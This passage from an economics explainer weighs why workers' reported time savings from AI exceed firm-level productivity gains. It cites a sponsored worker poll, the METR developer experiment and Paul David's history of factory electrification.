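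Workers may also keep part of the gain. Someone who finishes early and goes home on time is better off, even if the company's output doesn't change. EconoTimes' *Computer-Based U.S. Workers Report Higher Work Demands After AI Use* (2026) describes an October poll of 1,068 people with computer-based jobs. Only 26% of the AI users put saved time into additional tasks, though 46% said their employer expected them to handle more since they started using it. The time-tracking company Hubstaff paid for the poll, so it deserves little weight. But its results fit the calculation above, in which most of the saved time doesn't become output.

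Checking AI's work also takes time. A worker who answers carefully will subtract their own checking before reporting how much time AI saved, but is less likely to subtract the time colleagues spend reading a longer memo or correcting a mistake that got through. That extra time would reduce the company's gain but not the gains workers report, which could explain part of the difference. None of these surveys measured colleagues' extra time.

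People may also overestimate how much time AI saves them. In a 2025 experiment by the research organization METR, 16 experienced software developers did 246 tasks, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden on each. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, but afterwards believed that it had cut their time by 20%. AI coding tools have improved a lot since then, so the experiment is weak evidence about whether AI slows programmers down today, but it shows that skilled people can be wrong about whether a tool helps them. If workers in general report twice the time they save, the 2.2% would fall to 1.1%, which would close almost 60% of the gap between their reports and the executives'.

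### Waiting for the gains

*AI at Work, Quantified* quotes the economist Torsten Slok, who wrote that "AI is everywhere except in the incoming macroeconomic data". Robert Solow made almost the same remark about computers in 1987, and American productivity growth picked up in the mid-1990s.

The economic historian Paul David described an older case in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Factory owners at first used electric motors to turn the long shafts that steam engines had driven, and gained little. Large gains came in the 1920s, after owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory to suit the flow of work. The explanation that gains take time and the explanation that companies haven't redesigned work are therefore largely the same, because redesign takes years.

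The history makes delay plausible, but the argument is hard to refute because any disappointing figure can be taken to mean that the gains are still coming. A testable version would predict that firms that adopted AI early are now pulling ahead of similar firms that adopted it late, and that the share of companies with higher profits will start to rise. In McKinsey's data, that share has stayed flat at 37%. Gallup's transformation figure has risen to 14%, a small sign that work is changing, at least as employees see it.

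Gains from AI could take less time to arrive than those from electricity did, since a company can change how it handles invoices without constructing a new building. Repeating *Firm Data on AI* with the same firms would test this directly. If the executives' forecast of 1.4% over three years is right and the gains arrive evenly, the average reported effect should grow by nearly half a percentage point a year.
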